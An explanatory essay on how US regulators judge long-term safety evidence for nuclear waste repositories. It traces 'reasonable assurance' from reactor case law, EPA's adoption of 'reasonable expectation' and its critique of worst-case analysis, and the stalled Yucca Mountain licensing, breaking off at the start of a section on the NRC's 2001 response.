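# Reasonable expectation and multiple lines of argument as the standard of proof for nuclear waste repositories

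## What must be shown before a repository is sealed

A nuclear waste repository is a deep underground facility where an operator places radioactive waste with no intention of retrieving it. Most of this waste is spent fuel from power reactors and the high-level waste left after reprocessing such fuel. It has to stay away from people and the environment for hundreds of thousands of years, and deep disposal is currently the favoured way to do this, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013). Nobody can monitor a repository for that long, so a regulator must base approval on evidence other than a record of good performance, and must decide beforehand how much of that evidence is enough.

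The United States currently stores its spent fuel rather than disposing of it. Reactor operators keep the fuel in pools of water for several years and then move it to dry casks on the surface. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*, people manage stored fuel and can retrieve it, while disposal aims to isolate it without relying on anyone to manage the surface indefinitely.

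### How the barriers work together

A repository relies on several barriers, one inside another. The innermost is the waste form, the solid that holds the radioactive atoms. For spent fuel this is the ceramic uranium dioxide of the fuel pellets; for reprocessing waste it is usually glass. A container, normally metal, surrounds the waste form. In many designs, a buffer of bentonite, a clay that lets very little water through, fills the space between the container and the rock. The outermost barrier is the rock, which may be clay, granite, salt or, at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, volcanic tuff.

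The barriers work at different stages. The container keeps water off the waste. Once the container corrodes through, the waste form governs how fast radioactive atoms enter the water. A small share of the inventory, the instant release fraction, escapes almost at once. The rest comes out only as the solid dissolves, which for spent fuel is extremely slow in deep water that contains hydrogen and little oxygen. The buffer and the rock then hold back what has dissolved. In a good clay formation water hardly flows, so dissolved atoms move by diffusion. In *Final thoughts*, a review of some forty years of research on waste forms, Ewing and Grambow (2025) point out that the evidence for this comes mainly from the field and not from models: soluble substances such as chlorine-36 have taken many millions of years to migrate through clay rock. They give rough lifetimes of 100,000 years for the glass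 and millions of years for the clay.

A barrier that only delays the release of radioactive atoms still gives protection, because atoms decay in the meantime. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 6% of it remains after a barrier has held it for 100,000 years. But nearly all of the iodine-129 would remain after that time, because its half-life is around 16 million years. This partly explains why Ewing and Grambow see long-lived fission products that move easily in water as the main safety problem, rather than the plutonium that worries most people.

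The barriers also depend on one another. The rock controls how much water reaches the glass, which affects how long the glass lasts. The barriers also carry unequal weight in the calculations. Ewing and Grambow describe analyses in which a repository in clay still meets its dose limits even if the waste form dissolves instantly once the container has failed. They still think the waste form matters. A second barrier that could contain the waste for 100,000 years is worth having in case the analysts have misjudged the first.

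### What closure ends

Until closure, a repository is a supervised industrial site where staff can read instruments, inspectors can visit, and a crew can remove a faulty container. Closure is the sealing of the tunnels and shafts, after which safety must not depend on people looking after the site. A government may well go on monitoring for a century or two, but the argument for safety cannot count on it. Sealing also removes the access needed for repairs. Retrieval would mean mining back through the seals to containers in an unknown condition. A rich society that still remembered the site might manage this, but nobody can promise that a future society will.

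According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-closure Safety Case for Geological Repositories* (2004), showing that a repository is safe differs from showing that other nuclear facilities are safe because there is little chance to monitor or correct anything after closure, and because the long period involved brings its own uncertainties.

The developer also needs this evidence long before sealing. In most countries, the regulator must accept the developer's case for long-term safety before construction can begin. In the US, the developer applies first for authority to build and later for a licence to receive waste, so the regulator makes its initial judgement about long-term safety before there is a repository to inspect. The developer then updates the case with information gained during construction.

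A repository cannot be tested in advance over the full period its safety limits cover. The US limits for Yucca Mountain cover the first 10,000 years and then extend to 1 million years. An experiment that has run for forty years has covered 0.4% of the shorter period and 0.004% of the longer one. Even the first thousand years, when heat, water and mechanical stress interact in the rock within tens of metres of the waste, are twenty-five times as long as that experiment. The largest releases may also come much later. The US Department of Energy (DOE) once projected that releases from Yucca Mountain would peak after about 400,000 years.

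Researchers can test the parts of a repository separately by corroding metal, dissolving glass and measuring flow through rock, and they can speed up some of these processes with heat or harsher water. But heat does not speed up every process by the same factor, so a heated test of the whole system would change their relative rates and would not represent the real repository.

### From a failed container to a dose

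Dose measures the radiation a person receives, adjusted for the harm it does. The international unit is the sievert, and the doses discussed here are in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). US regulators use the rem and the millirem (mrem); 1 mSv is 100 mrem.

In 2008, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set dose limits for Yucca Mountain of 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 mrem a year from then until 1 million years. These are roughly a fiftieth and a seventh of the 700 mrem (7 mSv) a year that EPA estimated in 2005 for a Colorado resident's exposure to natural background radiation. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008) reports the Colorado estimate, which is useful here only as an order of magnitude, because EPA later decided that it could not estimate background at particular places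 well enough to base a limit on the comparison. EPA put the nominal cancer risk from 100 mrem at 5.75 in 100,000 for each year of exposure.

No instrument can measure a dose that someone will receive in the year 300,000, so the applicant calculates it. Performance assessment is the computer modelling that projects releases and doses from a repository, with their uncertainties. In outline, one run of such a model goes like this:

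1. A container corrodes through in, say, year 60,000.
2. Groundwater reaches the waste form. The instant release fraction dissolves, and the rest follows slowly.
3. The dissolved atoms move through the buffer and the rock. Some stick to minerals and some decay on the way.
4. What is left enters an aquifer and arrives at a well.
5. A person drinks the water and eats crops grown with it, and the model converts that intake into an annual dose.

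For drinking water alone, the last step is a sum over the radioactive substances in the well:

D = Σ (Cᵢ × U × kᵢ)

Here D is the annual dose, Cᵢ is the concentration of substance i in the water, U is the volume a person drinks in a year, and kᵢ is the dose per unit of that substance swallowed. Nearly all the difficulty lies in estimating Cᵢ, which depends on every earlier step. The person is also an assumption. EPA's rule for Yucca Mountain specifies a hypothetical "reasonably maximally exposed individual", whose location and habits put them towards the high end of plausible exposure.

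Nobody knows the true corrosion rate or groundwater speed, so analysts run the model many times with different plausible values and get a spread of doses. For Yucca Mountain, DOE reported in 2008 that the mean dose never rose above 2 mrem a year, a fiftieth of the later limit. The Congressional Research Service noted at the time that DOE had also cautioned that its estimate could change if someone successfully challenged the model's assumptions during licensing. A wide margin is only as reliable as the model that produced it, and Ewing and Grambow say that raising a calculated margin from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000 would add nothing to confidence.

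This is one reason developers now submit a safety case and not just a model. A safety case is the collected evidence, analyses and arguments that a facility is safe enough for the decision at hand. It includes the performance assessment and other material, such as what geologists have learned about the site, how similar materials have fared in nature, how the developer checked its own work, and which questions remain open. The Nuclear Energy Agency defines a repository as safe, in the technical sense, if it meets the relevant standards, so someone still has to write those standards and someone has to decide whether the applicant has met them.

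### Who decides

In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 split these jobs among three agencies. EPA sets the limits that protect the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turns those limits into detailed regulations and grants or refuses the licence. DOE finds the site, applies for the licence and must make the case for it, and would build and run the repository.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain* describes how technical staff review the application and publish a safety evaluation. Boards of three judges, drawn from lawyers, engineers and scientists, separately hear objections from other parties. The Commission, rather than the staff, then decides on the application, and a losing party can go to a federal appeals court.

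The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico is a working deep repository for transuranic waste from the nuclear weapons programme, not for spent fuel from power stations. Transuranic waste is material contaminated with plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. The waste at WIPP lies 2,150 feet (about 655 metres) underground, according to a 2019 DOE release reproduced on the blog Law in Action. DOE runs the plant, and EPA, not the NRC, certifies that it complies with the disposal standards.

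Three international bodies write guidance that national regulators draw on, but none of them issues licences. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) is part of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies. Much of its work on repositories is to gather and share what national programmes have learned about making a safety case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system, publishes safety standards, including one for geological repositories published in 2011. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body of specialists, and most national dose limits are based on its recommendations.

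### Where Yucca Mountain stands

Congress named Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only candidate site in 1987. DOE applied for permission to build in June 2008 and tried to withdraw the application in March 2010, after the Obama administration, facing opposition from Nevada, had decided to stop the project. A licensing board refused the withdrawal. Then the money ran short, and the board suspended the hearing on 30 September 2011.

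A federal court ordered the NRC in 2013 to carry on with the funds it still had, and the staff finished its safety evaluation in January 2015. The staff accepted DOE's evidence on long-term safety and found that the application met the regulatory requirements, except that DOE had not secured certain land and certain water rights. But the boards had admitted about 300 contentions against the application or its environmental review, and no board has ruled on them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *High-Level Waste Disposal* states that the hearing must finish before the NRC can make a licensing decision.

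That is still roughly the position. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026, updated in August) describes Yucca Mountain as the only authorised candidate for permanent disposal and records no new funding for it since fiscal year 2010. The power plants held about 99,000 metric tons of spent fuel in May 2026 and were adding about 2,200 a year. The repository in DOE's application would take 70,000 tons in all, so it would already be too small.

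Federal policy has begun to move elsewhere. In January 2026 DOE invited states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses, which could combine fuel production, reprocessing and final disposal. Twenty-six states responded. On 28 July the department signed memorandums of understanding with Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah, according to its *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026). Nuclear News' *A closer look at the initial NLIC selections* (2026) cautions that neither side has made a firm commitment. The law would probably have to change too. A DOE spokesperson singled out the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the exclusive site, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository 'remains dead'*. Nevada's two senators have reintroduced a bill to repeal that clause and revoke the licensing proceeding.

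Finland appears to have got further. Joule Post's *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks* (2026) reported in November that Finland had licensed the first permanent repository for spent fuel in October, though this is a single trade report.

EPA wrote the 15 and 100 mrem limits for Yucca Mountain alone. A repository in one of the five states would fall under EPA's older general standards unless EPA or Congress replaced them, so the next applicant may face different limits. That applicant will still rely on a few decades of experiments, field evidence from one site, and a model of a period that no one involved will live to see. How much of this evidence, and in what combination, should be enough?

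## Reasonable assurance, the standard taken from reactor licensing

When the NRC first wrote rules for repositories, it borrowed the standard of reasonable assurance from reactor licensing, where it is the level of confidence the agency requires before it lets anyone build or run a nuclear plant. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, regulators may license a reactor to operate only after finding that it will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", and they have consistently taken this to mean reasonable assurance of that protection. The courts have since ruled out several possible meanings of the phrase and left the agency to decide most of what it does mean.

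### Less certainty before construction than before operation

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). A company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fissile fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The design was fairly new, and the government's advisory committee on reactor safety had been "at best noncommittal" about it. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, still issued a provisional construction permit in 1956. Three labour unions objected, and a federal appeals court agreed with them that the Commission had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation.

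The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It read the regulations as requiring two findings. Before construction, the Commission needed enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor of the proposed general type could run at the proposed site without undue risk. Before operation, it needed reasonable assurance about the final design. The Commission had said it would demand a higher degree of assurance for the second finding. The Court thought this two-step approach sensible because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem during construction.

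So "reasonable assurance" could mean different levels of confidence, depending on what the regulator could still check later. Checking would continue under an operating licence. The company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each step, and the Commission could stop it at any of them.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He argued that once a company has spent millions, the momentum is on its side, and that "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The majority answered that the law barred the Commission from considering the company's investment, and that the company was building at its own risk. This answers the legal point better than it answers Douglas's concern that the Commission would be reluctant to reject a reactor after so much had been spent on it.

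DOE's two-stage licensing path at Yucca Mountain resembles the one for reactors. But a repository has no equivalent to running a reactor at low power to see how it performs.

### Neither proof beyond reasonable doubt nor a percentage

In the early 1970s, critics of reactor safety questioned regulators about accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water. The Commission replied that it did not claim "assurance" as an absolute, and that regulation was based on reasonable assurance. The D.C. Circuit (1975), a federal appeals court that reviews many agency decisions, quoted this reply in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

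A year later, in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976), the same court, the D.C. Circuit, had to decide how far the standard could fall short of an absolute one. Excavation for two reactors in Virginia had exposed a geological fault under the site. A local group argued that the utility had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the fault was not "capable", a regulatory term for a fault that might still move. Under one test, a fault was capable if it had moved at least once in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000.

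The court refused to read the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, into the rules. The rules used the phrase "without undue risk", which allows some risk, and their drafters could have required the criminal standard if they had wanted it. The licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with a clear preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the evidence for a claim clearly outweighs the evidence against it. The appeal board had declined to settle the question because it thought the evidence would satisfy any version of the standard, and the court agreed.

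That evidence was unusually good. Geologists had dated the fault's last movement in three ways. Saprolite, rock that has weathered in place into soft clay, lay undisturbed across the fault and was at least 500,000 years old. The overlying soil suggested an age of at least a million years, though the board trusted this method least. Crystals in joints that cut across the fault were at least 250 million years old. The court concluded that the saprolite alone proved the point beyond a reasonable doubt, so the choice of standard did not affect the result.

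A 500,000-year record of geological quiet is 12,500 times as long as the forty years a reactor is licensed to run, but only half as long as the million years covered by Yucca Mountain's limit. This makes it awkward to compare a reactor with a repository.

AmerGen, the operator of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, later wanted to run it for another twenty years, but a steel shell around the reactor had corroded. Opponents argued that reasonable assurance meant 95% confidence that the shell would stay thick enough. In the NRC's *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC* (2009), the Commission rejected this argument and held that reasonable assurance is not equivalent to a 95% "(or any other percent)" confidence level. It depends on technical judgement about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations, which the applicant has to show by a preponderance of the evidence.

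An applicant must prove each disputed fact, such as how fast the steel is corroding, by a preponderance of the evidence. Together, the established facts must provide reasonable assurance that the reactor is safe, which requires more than showing that it is 51% likely to be safe.

A reactor applicant can establish reasonable assurance largely by complying with the regulations. *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a law journal article, describes compliance as creating a presumption of reasonable assurance, which holds unless someone can point to circumstances that cast doubt on it. *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC* (1975), a case summary from the Environmental Law Reporter, describes a similar ruling about the Maine Yankee plant, that the NRC did not have to make a further finding of reasonable assurance on top of its safety rules and its environmental review. The standard is therefore only as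 demanding as the rules behind it, which regulators can write using experience from operating reactors.

### What supports the standard at a reactor

The reactor siting rules that the court applied at North Anna stated that regulators did not yet have enough experience to write detailed standards. In the meantime, safeguards were to "reflect the lack of certainty that only experience can provide". The regulators could expect to gain that experience, because a reactor's first licence runs for up to forty years, during which inspectors can measure how the plant is ageing and order repairs.

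Oyster Creek shows how much of the assurance can come from this. In the 1980s, water had leaked into sand packed against the outside of the steel shell and rusted it. The operator removed the sand, cleaned the steel and coated it with epoxy. By the time of the renewal hearing, the licensing board put the remaining margin, the thickness of steel above the required minimum, at no less than 0.064 inches (1.6 mm). It thought further corrosion unlikely. If corrosion did resume, the board expected it to remove at most 0.0035 inches a year, and AmerGen had promised to measure the shell every four years. The arithmetic runs as follows:

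- Loss between two measurements: 4 × 0.0035 = 0.014 inches, under a quarter of the margin.
- Loss over the full twenty years: 20 × 0.0035 = 0.070 inches, slightly more than the margin.

At the pessimistic rate, then, the shell could be counted on to pass only if someone kept measuring it. The board had other reasons for confidence, including the coating and the removal of the sand, but the measurements were a safeguard in case those reasons proved wrong.

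Some of the protection did fail. During a shutdown in late 2008, AmerGen found a quarter-inch blister in the epoxy with a six-inch rust stain below it. A seal had cracked. A temporary coating meant to keep water away from the shell during refuelling had peeled, and water had got into four of the ten bays around the shell's base. AmerGen repaired the blister and the seal and inspected the bays again. It calculated that the steel under the blister had lost 0.0034 inches, about one year's loss at the board's pessimistic rate. The stain was also visible in a video from 2006, which the company had shot for information and not as part of its formal inspection, but it was missed at the time.

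The NRC declined to reopen the hearing over these findings. The Third Circuit left the renewal in place in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), noting that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes a scientific determination of this kind.

Evidence from other sites can also help. The North Anna plant had a new lake beside it, and the local group feared that the weight of the water might make the fault move. Investigators noted that the United States alone had some 28,000 reservoirs, while only twelve reservoirs worldwide were documented to have caused earthquakes. In those twelve cases, the earthquakes began within a year of filling, and three years had already passed at North Anna. According to a separate theoretical study, the risk was "vanishingly small". The utility still had to install a network of earthquake sensors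 in case both studies were wrong.

A repository developer has no record of old repositories to draw on. The reactor standard fits a repository quite well until closure, but for the period afterwards the regulator would have to reach the same level of assurance without the inspections and repairs that supported it at Oyster Creek.

### Part 60 and its separate limits

In 1983 the NRC applied the term to disposal in a rule known as Part 60, from its place in the federal regulations, which required reasonable assurance that a repository would meet its long-term objectives. The NRC acknowledged in Section 60.101 that proof in the ordinary sense was not available for performance over thousands of years, and accepted that reasonable assurance would have to rest on a different kind of evidence.

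Part 60 partly made up for this by testing the barriers one at a time. Besides the limits on the repository as a whole, it set numerical requirements for three of its parts, often called subsystem requirements:

- how long the containers had to hold the waste;
- how fast radioactive material could leave the engineered barriers after that;
- how long groundwater had to take to travel from the repository to the accessible environment.

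This resembles defence in depth at a reactor, where several protective systems overlap so that one failure does not cause an accident. It also gives the regulator questions that look easier to answer than what dose a farmer will receive in the year 300,000. One is how long a container will last, which a metallurgist can at least begin to test.

The trouble is that estimates for the parts share most of the uncertainties of the whole. Groundwater is the clearest example. In a simple model, the time water takes to cross a stretch of rock is:

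t = (L × n) / q

Here L is the length of the path, n is the fraction of the rock's volume that the water flows through, and q is the volume of water crossing each square metre in a year. If the analysts put q at a tenth of its true value, the real travel time is a tenth of their estimate. More water than they assumed may also reach the containers and corrode them sooner, and more is available to carry dissolved waste away. The one mistake makes all three estimates wrong, along with the calculated dose. A repository that passed all three tests on the wrong value of q would appear to have passed three independent checks, although all three relied on the same estimate.

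A separate limit can also misdirect effort. Ewing and Grambow describe clay repositories that meet their dose limits even without a durable waste form. For such a repository, a strict limit on the release rate would cost money and barely change the dose.

There is still a case for separate limits despite these arguments. The overlap is large but not total, since a bad weld shortens a container's life without making groundwater move faster. A minimum for each barrier also stops a developer from relying almost entirely on the one that performs best in the model.

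The NRC dropped the separate limits for Yucca Mountain in 2001, a change the law already favored. In 1992 Congress had told EPA to write standards for the site that limited the dose to individuals, and told the NRC to bring its own requirements into line. The NRC (2001) explained that these health-based standards were to be the only ones for the repository's performance after closure, whereas Part 60 set numerical limits for each subsystem. It wrote a new rule, Part 63, rather than amend the old one. Part 63 still required both natural and engineered barriers, but the NRC would now judge how they performed together.

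Nevada objected that this weakened the requirement for multiple barriers, since a barrier with no minimum to meet might contribute very little. The state challenged the rule in court along with Clark County and the city of Las Vegas. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck out the 10,000-year cut-off that the NRC had taken over from EPA, which is why the limits now extend to a million years. The court otherwise found the NRC's licensing requirements "neither unlawful nor arbitrary and capricious". To pass that test, an agency must stay within the law and make a reasoned choice. A rule can pass even if separate limits would have made the repository safer, so the ruling settled Nevada's legal claim but left the engineering argument largely unresolved.

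The argument could matter again because the NRC left Part 60 in place for every site other than Yucca Mountain. A repository in one of the five states now talking to DOE could face the separate limits unless the NRC rewrites the rule. The term "reasonable assurance" would also return under Part 60. EPA had objected to using it for disposal, although the NRC has maintained that it means the same as EPA's replacement, "reasonable expectation".

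## Reasonable expectation and the reasons for adopting it

Reasonable expectation is the standard of proof that EPA chose for the period after closure, when nobody can be counted on to inspect or repair a repository. The regulator must be satisfied, based on the full record, that the repository will meet its limits, but does not need absolute proof. EPA introduced the term in 1985 in its general standards for disposal and used it again for Yucca Mountain in June 2001. NRC adopted it five months later.

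### How the term entered the 1985 rule

EPA published a draft of the general standards in December 1982. A panel of its independent Science Advisory Board held nine public meetings on the draft the following year. The panel thought the limits on releases were too strict compared with other risks society accepts. It also worried that uncertainties in projections over thousands of years would make compliance hard to demonstrate. It recommended loosening the level of protection at least tenfold.

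EPA refused to loosen the limits. It responded to the panel's concern about uncertainty mainly by changing what an applicant had to prove (Federal Register, 1985). It added a paragraph on proof, section 191.13(b), and fuller guidance on the calculations, which allowed some projections to exceed the limits and let regulators judge compliance on the projections they found more realistic. Although EPA introduced "reasonable expectation" as an alternative to weaker protection, it also made the probabilities attached to the limits ten times less strict, so the limits became somewhat easier to meet.

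Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Containment requirements*, performance assessments "need not provide complete assurance" of compliance, because substantial uncertainties inevitably remain over the long periods involved. Proof of a repository's future performance "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". The regulator instead needs a reasonable expectation of compliance, based on the record before it.

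EPA took much of this wording from a paragraph in the NRC's Part 60, which made the same concession about proof but kept the term "reasonable assurance". EPA said its intent was similar, but it changed the term because "reasonable assurance" had "come to be associated with a level of confidence" that might not suit very long-term projections. It did not explain in 1985 what that level was or how the association had arisen.

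The agencies still differed after the change. In 1986, NRC staff who were fitting Part 60 to EPA's limits still used "reasonable assurance" for the confidence an applicant had to provide. EPA evidently thought its own term needed more explanation. According to workshop notes on the NRC's website, a later working draft of the standards included a new section on "what reasonable expectation is not".

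Minnesota challenged the "reasonable expectation" standard in court, arguing that it gave regulators so much discretion that it offered no assurance of protecting the public. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1987). The judges thought that demanding "proof which is scientifically impossible to obtain" would be irrational, and that some discretion was unavoidable given the state of the science. They sent the disposal standards back to EPA for other reasons, and Congress reinstated most of them in 1992.

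The ruling established that EPA could lawfully require less than absolute proof. But the NRC did not require absolute proof either, so the ruling gave no reason to prefer EPA's term to the NRC's.

### Four characteristics, with examples

Congress also exempted Yucca Mountain from the general standards in 1992. Section 197.14 of EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001) defines reasonable expectation for the site. The NRC copied the definition almost word for word into its own rule, *§ 63.304 Reasonable expectation*. Both versions require the Commission to be satisfied "that compliance will be achieved based upon the full record before it", then list four characteristics of the standard.

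Reasonable expectation requires less than absolute proof because nobody can prove with certainty what will happen in the distant future. DOE cannot prove, for example, that no large meteorite will strike Yucca Mountain, and the 2001 rule did not require it to. DOE could leave out of its performance assessment any natural event with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in the first 10,000 years, which is about 1 in 100 million per year. EPA's examples included a cataclysmic meteorite impact and a new volcano outside the known volcanic areas. The Commission could therefore grant a licence knowing that such a disaster was still possible.

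The standard also allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections. The designer of a reactor that will run for forty years can learn a lot from local weather records, but rainfall over 10,000 years depends on changes in climate that no weather station has recorded. EPA required DOE to vary the climate, geology and water flow in its model using "cautious, but reasonable assumptions". It suggested looking at evidence from the Quaternary, roughly the last two million years, which includes several ice ages. This will give a much wider range of rainfall than a reactor designer would use. DOE has to carry the whole range through the calculation, but it does not fail the standard just because the range is wide.

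Analysts may not leave out something important just because they cannot quantify it precisely. For example, EPA conceded in the Federal Register that nobody could produce a "correct" estimate of the chance that people will accidentally drill into the repository, but it still wanted analysts to consider that chance. For Yucca Mountain, EPA followed advice from the National Academy of Sciences and made drilling a separate test. DOE must assume that a crew exploring for groundwater drills one hole straight through a corroded container and into the aquifer below, at the earliest time when the crew could hit a container without noticing. DOE then calculates the resulting dose.

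Some commenters objected that people looking for water would drill in the valleys rather than on top of a mountain. EPA agreed that this was more likely, but kept the test because nobody could rule out drilling on the mountain. The test does not require an estimate of how likely drilling is, so the lack of a good estimate does not justify ignoring drilling.

The same rule covers processes that help the repository contain waste. If analysts did not know how strongly the rock would hold back a dissolved radioactive element, EPA wanted them to use a justified range of values. Assuming, for the sake of caution, that the rock would hold back none of it would leave out a process that may matter a great deal. EPA also warned DOE not to substitute expert opinion for field and laboratory studies simply to save money or meet a schedule.

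Under reasonable expectation, analysts should consider the full range of defensible values, not only the extremes. Suppose tests at a site suggest that between 1 and 20 millimetres of water a year will seep into the tunnels, most likely about 5. The analyst would run the model many times with values from the whole range, so that many runs use values near 5 and a few use values near 20. A worst-case analysis would use 20 in every run. The applicant must also defend the range. If the tests cannot rule out 40 millimetres, a range that stops at 20 is not defensible, however many times the analyst runs the model.

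### The full record and qualitative judgement

The words "full record" mean that the Commission considers more than the calculated dose. The NRC said it could also consider factors such as DOE's quality assurance, staff training, emergency plan and operating procedures. This makes sense even for a calculation about the far future because, for example, a low dose is weaker evidence if the corrosion data behind it came from a laboratory that did not calibrate its instruments.

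The record also includes what opponents establish at the hearing. The Yucca Mountain hearing is unfinished, so the Commission does not yet have a full record. Its staff accepted DOE's evidence on long-term safety, but the Commission has never decided whether it has a reasonable expectation that the repository would comply.

In section 63.101 of its rule, reproduced by FindLaw, the NRC expects most of the evidence to come from complex models based on limited data. The data come from field and laboratory tests, site monitoring and studies of natural analogues, which are natural systems that have undergone a relevant process for a very long time. Expert judgement may supplement the data.

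The section also allows the Commission to supplement the numbers with qualitative judgements, for example by treating the diversity of the barriers as a sign of how resilient the repository is. Two designs might each have a calculated dose of 5 mrem a year. One relies almost entirely on a very corrosion-resistant container. The other has a cheaper container, but its waste form dissolves slowly and the surrounding rock holds back most of what escapes. If metallurgists have overestimated how long the metal will last, the first design loses most of its protection and the second loses much less. The Commission could therefore have more confidence in the second design, even though the calculated doses are equal.

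The Commission "may" consider the diversity of barriers, which restores part of what the NRC gave up when it dropped Part 60's separate limits for individual barriers. But the section does not require the Commission to consider diversity and sets no minimum, so an applicant cannot tell beforehand how much a more diverse set of barriers will help its case.

EPA had taken a firmer approach in 1985, when it added six "assurance requirements" to the numerical limits. These applied no matter how good the projections looked. For instance, a developer had to use both engineered and natural barriers, mark the site permanently, and keep most of the waste recoverable for a reasonable period after disposal. Each requirement was meant to limit the harm if some part of the projection was wrong. The NRC objected that EPA had no authority to impose them, and the agencies agreed that the NRC would put equivalent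 requirements into its own rules for the facilities it licensed. EPA left them out of the Yucca Mountain standards because the NRC's proposed rule already contained similar ones.

### EPA's argument against the reactor standard

The NRC had proposed in 1999 to use "reasonable assurance" for Yucca Mountain. EPA objected, both in its comments on that proposal and in its own 2001 rule. Put together, its argument runs like this:

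1. Regulators can check how a reactor performs and order corrections if the predictions were wrong.
2. Nobody can do the same for a repository over the thousands of years that matter.
3. "Reasonable assurance" comes from reactor licensing and has come to suggest worst-case values for important inputs.
4. A calculation that combines many worst cases describes a situation with little or no chance of occurring, and can hide the processes that will really decide how the repository performs.
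5. Such a calculation may not even give an upper limit on the dose, if the analysts do not understand the processes well enough.
6. Regulators should therefore use a standard that makes them look at the uncertainties directly.

The contrast between reactors and repositories is sound. The Oyster Creek case showed that a regulator can learn a lot by measuring a steel shell every few years. A repository also offers some chance to learn before closure, and the NRC gave the example of 50 years of operation and 50 years of monitoring. But those 100 years are only 1% of the first 10,000, and DOE once expected the largest releases from Yucca Mountain hundreds of thousands of years later.

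This contrast alone does not favour EPA's standard, because a regulator who cannot correct a mistake might reasonably want more confidence beforehand rather than a different kind of confidence. EPA's case therefore depends heavily on its claim that worst-case calculations are a bad way to get that extra confidence.

EPA's comments to the NRC described how worst cases pile up. An analyst might pick extreme values for rainfall, for seepage into the tunnels and for flow through the rock above the water table, then add equally extreme assumptions about the engineered barriers. If n inputs are independent and each has a probability p of being as bad as the value the analyst chose, the probability that all of them are that bad is:

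P = pⁿ

If p is 5%, the joint probability is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, for three inputs and about 1 in 3 million for five. A licensing decision based on the five-input calculation would depend on a combination that almost certainly will not happen.

However, EPA's examples are not independent, because more rain generally means more seepage and more flow through the rock. If the three always moved together, the chance of all three being in their worst 5% at once would still be 5%, which a careful regulator should not ignore. The argument against combining worst-case values is much stronger for inputs that have little to do with one another, such as rainfall and the quality of a weld. To know which case applies, the analyst has to understand how the inputs are related, which a list of worst values does not show.

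Worst-case assumptions can also keep analysts from learning useful information. Suppose they assume, to be safe, that every container fails after 1,000 years. The calculated dose will then be the same whether the developer uses a good alloy or a poor one. Nobody will have much reason to study how the metal corrodes, even though corrosion may determine when releases actually begin.

A "bounding" analysis tries to show that the true dose cannot exceed some figure, so that the analyst does not need to know the true dose. EPA also warned that if analysts do not fully understand the uncertainties, the "results of bounding analyses may not be bounding at all". Suppose an analyst assumes that water seeps evenly through solid rock and uses the fastest flow measured in any rock sample. If much of the water runs down fractures between the samples, the true flow could be many times faster than the supposed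 maximum, because the analyst's model of the rock leaves out the fractures.

It is not always clear which end of a range is the pessimistic one, either. The concentration of a radioactive substance in well water is roughly:

C = R / V

Here R is the amount that reaches the aquifer in a year and V is the volume of water it mixes with. Faster groundwater may dissolve more waste, raising R, but it also brings more water to dilute the waste, raising V. If R doubles and V triples, the concentration falls by a third. An analyst who chose the fastest flow as the "worst case" would then underestimate the dose. This is a good reason to run the model over the whole range of flow rates.

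Bounding analyses are still useful. EPA asked for caution in using them, and they work well where analysts firmly understand what sets the limit. For example, a repository cannot release more plutonium than it contains.

EPA also told the NRC that extra margins from worst-case assumptions would alter EPA's standard. Congress had given EPA the job of setting the level of protection, and EPA had set a limit of 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years. If worst-case inputs raised the calculated dose to ten times the mean, a repository would need a mean dose of no more than 1.5 mrem a year to pass, and the NRC would in effect have made EPA's limit ten times stricter. EPA also thought that extreme assumptions went against the National Academy's advice to be "cautious, but reasonable".

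The weakest part of the argument is the claim that "reasonable assurance" had come to mean worst-case inputs. EPA presented this as a connotation the term had acquired, not as something the NRC's rules required. Another commenter told the NRC that most people who worked on high-level waste thought "reasonable assurance" was the more stringent term, which suggests that the impression was at least widespread. But if the NRC did not read the term this way, the objections to worst-case analysis give no reason to abandon it, even if they are all correct.

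EPA also cited its experience using reasonable expectation to certify WIPP, which in 2001 was the only deep repository for radioactive waste in the United States to have gone through regulatory approval. The NRC had applied "reasonable assurance" to shallow burial of waste and to the decommissioning of old facilities, but never to a deep repository. The WIPP certification shows that a regulator can reach a decision using EPA's term. It is less useful for comparing the two terms, because it is a single case and EPA both wrote the standard for WIPP and judged whether the plant met it.

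### The NRC's answer in November 2001

EPA had allowed the NRC to use its own approach to the level of confidence, without adopting EPA's term, provided that approach included the four characteristics.

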